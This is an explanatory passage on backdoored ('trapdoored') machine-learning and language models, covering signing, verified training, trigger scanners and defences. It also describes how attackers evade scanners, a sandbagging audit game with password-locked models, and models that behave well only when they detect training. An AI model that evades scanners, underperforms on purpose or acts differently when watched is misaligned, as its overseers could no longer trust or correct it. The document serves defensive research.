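A released model often goes through several of these stages, and a trapdoor can enter at any of them. A complete check has to cover every stage and confirm that each one starts from exactly the file the previous one produced.

| Stage | What a checker needs |
|---|---|
| Base training | The data, code and public seed, with an exact repeat or a proof of training |
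| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The same evidence, starting from the verified base weights |
| Merging or editing of weights | A published program that makes the change, which the checker runs again |
| Quantisation | The exact rounding rule and any data it uses |
| Compilation | The source code, a reproducible build and a check of the compiler |
| Serving | Evidence that the server runs the verified file, such as a certificate from a security chip |

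Legitimate changes to the weights also belong in this record. Eggen and colleagues, for example, add an extra layer before training and later merge it into the output layer, so the finished file has a standard architecture. An honest developer might merge layers too, so a checker who sees only that file cannot tell whether the merge included an edit. If the developer publishes the merging program, the checker can repeat the merge and compare the results.

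The last stage matters most to people who use a model over the internet. If the bank only sends applications to Snoogle's server, it never sees the file that makes the decisions, so Snoogle could verify one model in public and run another.

### What signing a model proves

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that publishers sign their models, as many software developers already sign programs. The publisher hashes the model's files and signs the hash with a temporary key. A certificate, valid for about ten minutes, links the key to the publisher's account with a service such as Google or Microsoft. The signature then goes into a public log that nobody can change without being noticed.

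Checking the signature confirms that the holder of this account released exactly this file. If the hosting website or a hacker altered a single weight afterwards, the check would fail. This is a realistic danger. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite the discovery of 1,681 leaked access keys for the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The public log also makes it harder to send one customer a special version, because others can see every version the publisher has signed.

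Signing takes little time. Hashing and signing the files of Llama-3.1-8B took 1.5 seconds on a powerful computer, and the 2.3 terabytes of Llama-3.1-405B took about 32 minutes. Even so, fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face used the site's older signing system.

A signature does not show how the publisher made the model or how the model behaves. If Snoogle plants a trapdoor and then signs the file, the signature is still valid. But if someone later found the key to the trapdoor, the signature would stop Snoogle from plausibly denying that it released the file.

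## What inspection and neutralisation still contribute

Each proof that a trapdoor is undetectable applies only to a particular construction and certain examiners, and most also rely on an unproven assumption.

| Construction | What the attacker controls | Examiners the proof covers | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier-feature key (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The random weights | Efficient ones who see the whole model | Certain lattice problems are hard |
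| ReLU key (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The random weights | Efficient ones who see the whole model | Finding a hidden group in a random network is hard |
| Collision key (Bogdanov and colleagues) | The random first layer | All, though they may have a small advantage | None |
| Edited final layers (Choudhary and colleagues) | The finished weights | Efficient ones who see all the weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
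| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The model's structure | Efficient ones who can only submit inputs | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |

In every row, the attacker builds part of the model directly. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, notes that trapdoors planted by attackers who can only train a model on poisoned data may therefore still be detectable.

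### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a cryptographic key

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a result that favours the defender. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, and this rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The argument has four steps:

1. The attacker uses the rule to label a set of inputs as triggers or non-triggers, and trains the model on them.
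2. If the attack works, the finished model also distinguishes triggers from non-triggers among new inputs.
3. The training program has therefore learned the rule from labelled examples.
4. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same program and obtain an equally good copy of the rule.

If a rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two secret rules of the same form. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together, but neither side did better than chance when recovering the secret meant solving a hard cryptographic problem.

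The defender still needs labelled examples of triggers, which may be the hardest part. The theorem also does not cover tampered random values, edited weights, or training inputs the attacker has optimised to fit a secret key, but exact verification with a public seed rules out the first two. Verified training can therefore make inspection easier by blocking the methods that most of the undetectable constructions use.

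### Scanning language models for triggers

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on the tendency of models with trapdoors to memorise their poisoned examples unusually well. When the scanner prompts such a model with the formatting markers that structure a conversation, the model often reproduces pieces of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. A trigger typically draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and makes its output much less random, so the scanner then looks for strings with these effects. An incomplete trigger often works too, so the scanner does not have to find the exact phrase.

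*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler method on about 800 models with trapdoors. It inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often the model misbehaved. This takes 3.6 million answers per model. The examiner has to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for and where in the prompt the trigger goes, and in this test the real trigger was deliberately included among the candidates. If the trigger were a pair of these tokens, testing all 576 million pairs would take about 86 billion answers.

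Khilar's method examines a suspect fine-tuned model without running it. It subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned models. For example, a score of 9 is unremarkable for a token that averages 8 in clean models with a standard deviation of 2, but a score of 4 is suspicious for a token that averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, because it is six standard deviations above the mean.

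The table gives the main results. The scanner's figures come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

| Method | What the examiner needs | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed response to the trigger | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Token search (Hughes and colleagues) | Ability to run the model, the type of misbehaviour and the trigger's position | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17 | Very common in some models |
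| Weight comparison (Khilar) | The weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned models | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary cases | 0 of 6 clean models in a separate test |

These samples are small. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 13. Khilar's 14 models each had fewer than 400 million weights, far fewer than the models most people use.

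The token search produced many false alarms because some models misbehave no matter what one adds to the prompt. For example, 97% of the random tokens made one safety classifier label harmful requests as safe. Finding a token that causes misbehaviour therefore does not prove that anyone planted a trapdoor, although Hughes and colleagues consider such a fragile model suspicious in itself.

### Trapdoors that scanners miss

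*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a test of Microsoft's scanner on 18 models whose poisoned behaviour had no explicit trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, but it extracted fragments of the biased content from all 18, so a person reading its output might have noticed something wrong.

Some methods find phrases related to a trigger but not the trigger itself. In a test reported in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them activated the trapdoor. An investigator could still have used them as clues.

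Trapdoors may also rely on parts of the network that are used for ordinary processing. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines models that switch language when the input contains a trigger planted during pretraining. Some of the components that responded to the trigger also processed French or German in normal text. A scanner that looks for an isolated, abnormal component could therefore miss such a trapdoor.

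Attackers who know how a scanner works can also train a model to evade it. Khilar added the scanner's score to the training objective as a penalty, so that the model learned the trapdoor while keeping the score low. The scanner then failed to identify the trigger at every penalty strength tested, although the trigger still worked every time and the model's normal accuracy was unchanged. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined in each model, so a scanner that reported several candidates might catch it, but would probably raise more false alarms.

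Even without changing the training method, an attacker can train model after model, run a public scanner on each in private, and release only one that passes. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 models, or about one in eight, so an attacker would need about eight attempts on average if attempts are independent. The BADA55 researchers got past public tests of curves in the same way, by generating candidates until one passed.

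### Auditing a model for hidden behaviour

An audit can combine many methods and need not focus on trigger phrases. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) staged a contest between two teams. The first team prepared five versions of a language model with 70 billion weights. Two were made to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

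The second team had to identify the two underperforming models among the five. It could inspect the models' internal activity and compare them with a weaker model that it knew to be harmless. After 160 hours, it classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, still fewer than tossing a coin would get on average.

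One of the team's techniques was a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, probes detected imminent misbehaviour almost perfectly in earlier experiments with planted triggers. In the contest, they correctly raised suspicion about one model, but the distracting habits also caused false alarms. Taylor and colleagues caution that one contest with a single team of auditors cannot establish a general success rate. The contest does suggest that results from cooperative experiments may not carry over to models designed to mislead an auditor.

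### When it is possible to recognise a trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider an easier task: deciding whether one particular input is a trigger. A bank could run such a check on every application it receives. They describe the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an honest classifier f from a known class of functions.
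2. Chance selects a trigger x* from this distribution.
3. The attacker picks another classifier f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but may disagree on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, and has to say which.

The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could make the two cases look alike, and the defender could only guess.

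With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of winning is about

1 − c · d · ε

but never less than ½. Here c is a constant and d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rule "approve if income is above a threshold" has a VC dimension of 1. By moving the threshold, one can approve or refuse any single income, but one cannot refuse the higher of two incomes and approve the lower. The defender therefore does well when the class is simple or the trapdoor affects very few inputs.

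The defence trains a replacement on a sample of the suspect classifier's answers and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. If a trapdoor affects one input in a million, about 82% of samples of 200,000 inputs will contain none of the altered answers. A replacement trained on such a sample learns nothing about the trapdoor. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

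This strategy takes far too long for many classes of functions. But Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender can win the game for any class that an efficient program can learn from examples. Defence can even be easier than learning. In a decision tree, each input goes through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a final answer, called a leaf. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and the inputs are random bits. Leaves at least 30 tests deep together receive at most about one input in a million. If a trapdoor affects fewer than one input in 2⁶⁰, the trigger must reach a leaf that deep in either the honest tree or the altered one, and a random trigger would rarely do so in the honest tree. So the defender only has to check how deep the input goes.

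For general computer circuits, no efficient defence exists if secure obfuscation is possible. In the construction that shows this, however, a defender who had the secret used to build the circuit could easily recognise the trigger. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest studying defenders who know more about how a function was made. Verifiable generation would provide such information.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

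A user may be able to disable a trapdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a variant of randomised smoothing that averages the model's answers to noisy copies of an input instead of taking the most common one. They prove that if two inputs are less than σ apart, their averaged answers will be very close, however maliciously someone built the model. The defence works only if the user chooses σ well above the largest change the key holder might make and the noise is generated honestly.

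In the loan example, the bank could average the classifier's decisions over all requested amounts within 500 dollars of the real one. It would average from 19,500 to 20,500 dollars for a request of 20,000, and from 19,513 to 20,513 for a "cleaned" request of 20,013. The two ranges share 987 of their 1,000 dollars, so the approval rates can differ by at most 1.3 percentage points. But if the key changed the amount by 2,000 dollars, the ranges would not overlap and the guarantee would give no protection.

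An attacker who knows σ can design a trapdoor that needs a larger change to the input. Error-correcting codes, for example, would help a signature trapdoor survive the noise, because they can recover a message even when parts of it are damaged. The user can respond with more noise, but this also hides real differences between inputs and lowers accuracy. In Collins and colleagues' Fourier-feature network, noise strong enough to mask the key would probably destroy most of what the classifier had learned, because random changes much smaller than the key already scramble its features.

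An attacker who targets a particular input can also corrupt the model's answers for all the inputs around it. Averaging those answers would then give a wrong result, and the bank would probably notice no loss of accuracy on ordinary applications.

### Oblivious defence

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* by querying the model at ordinary, random inputs instead of ones near the suspicious input. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

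They illustrate it with a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results. To add 7 and 5 modulo 10, the user might pick u = 6. The first two results should be 3 and 9, which add to 2, the correct answer. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the user repeats the process with new values of u and takes the most common result. Corrupting only P's answer for 7 + 5 would not help an attacker.

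The same idea works for a model whose correct answers lie close to a linear function. The user picks two random inputs on a straight line through the suspicious one and uses the model's answers there to predict the correct answer at the suspicious input. The user repeats this several times and takes the median prediction. Suppose the correct score is 2x + 1 and a trapdoor makes the model return 500 at x = 10. If the model correctly returns 5 at x = 2 and 9 at x = 4, extending the line through those points to x = 10 gives the correct score of 21.

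This defence requires neither access to the weights nor new training data. But extending the line magnifies small errors. In the basic version, a model with 100 input numbers must usually be accurate to within 0.0005 to guarantee that the corrected answer is accurate to within 1. An improved version relaxes this requirement if any random errors in the true labels are harmless.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to produce an entirely clean model for some tasks with yes-or-no inputs. The method requires the correct answers to be close to a combination of a few strong patterns, as they are in shallow decision trees. The defender uses the suspect model only to find these patterns, then uses fresh data to work out how much each one matters. The attacker therefore has almost no influence on the result.

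Both methods depend on the structure of the real task. The proofs apply only when the inputs are evenly distributed over a known set and the correct answers follow a simple form. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy but may have no way to confirm that loan risk is nearly linear. If loan risk is nearly linear, the bank could perhaps fit its own linear model to its records and do without Snoogle. The researchers prove that no such defence can work for every possible task. Nobody has shown that a general language model's answers have the structure these methods need.

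### What further training removes

Ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably remove trapdoors, and some provably survive any amount of gradient descent. In one case from Khilar's experiments with 17 models, training on all of the defender's clean data lowered the trigger's success rate only from 100% to 99%. Other trapdoors fade after enough clean training, as the triggers did in the poisoning experiments described earlier.

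The content of the new training data can matter more than the amount. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, training on a single correct answer to a question from the affected test restored full performance in the underperforming models, while training on other tests did not help. A defender therefore has to know which behaviour to correct, but a defender worried about an unknown trigger usually lacks that information.

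*Compositional Threat Analysis* cites better results from targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. This made trapdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger, but success in the tested models doesn't guarantee success in others.

Removing parts of the network had mixed results. Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads, the components that link different parts of a text. Triggers that switch off refusals then worked about 10% of the time, down from about 21%, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. But removal did not reliably eliminate triggers that made answers more negative. With 90% of the targeted parts removed, these triggers worked more often, between 61% and 81% of the time, even though the models did no better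 than guessing on general knowledge.

Even someone who knows the trigger may not know what to remove from the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes internal features that identify triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet switching many of them off rarely stops the unwanted behaviour. A simpler remedy is to delete the trigger from every prompt. In one of Khilar's tests, deleting a single recovered token reduced the attack's average success rate from 100% to 5% without lowering accuracy.

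### Harmful behaviour without an attacker

A fully verified training run can still produce an unsafe model. Models differ from cryptographic constants in this respect. Cryptographers have good reason to trust a random curve that passes the standard tests, but honestly trained classifiers usually have adversarial examples, which skilled outsiders can find without a key. If the bank trained its own loan classifier from a public seed, an applicant might still find a small change to the application that turned a refusal into an approval, and repeating the training run exactly would reproduce this weakness.

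Honest training can also produce harmful behaviour that resembles a trapdoor. Taylor and colleagues explain that a model might learn to hide an ability after a clumsy attempt to make it forget dangerous knowledge. Christiano and colleagues are particularly concerned about a model that behaves well when it recognises signs of training and badly when they are missing. Nobody planted the "trigger" in this case, which is a situation that rarely occurred during training.

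Their theorem does not cover this danger, because the trigger is not a random choice. A replacement model trained in a similar way might learn the same bad behaviour. They see more promise in defences that examine how the model reaches its answer, as the decision-tree check does, but say the field has few examples.

### Whether to spend first on testing or verification

For most existing models, testing costs much less than retraining. If each answer in the token search takes 200 tokens, including the prompt, searching a model with 8 billion weights takes about 8 hours on one processor and costs roughly 16 dollars, under the same assumptions as the earlier estimates. Slow text generation could make both figures several times higher. Retraining the model on 15 trillion tokens would cost about a million dollars. Testing can also find harmful behaviour that nobody planted, and it is the only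 option when a developer has published only the weights.

But these methods have mostly succeeded against attackers who did not try to evade them. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume it could contain a trapdoor. Testing cannot remove this doubt, because an undetectable trapdoor can make a fragile classifier look exactly like a robust one. If the bank knew an honest training method had produced its classifier, it could rely on whatever researchers had established about that method. However, Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that proving the training was honest takes much more computation than the training itself.

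Choudhary and colleagues draw a different conclusion from their own undetectable trapdoor and recommend methods that disable trapdoors without identifying them. These methods could protect people who can't influence the developer, but so far the strongest guarantees apply only to small changes or simple tasks. Microsoft recommends using its scanner alongside a secure development process, testing before release and monitoring afterwards.

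Someone choosing among existing models should put resources into testing first. A developer about to train a model that will be widely used should first commit to the data and code and take the seed from a beacon. These steps take very little work compared with a full proof or an independent repeat of the run, and they have to happen before training begins. Outsiders can test the finished weights at any time, including with scanners invented later.
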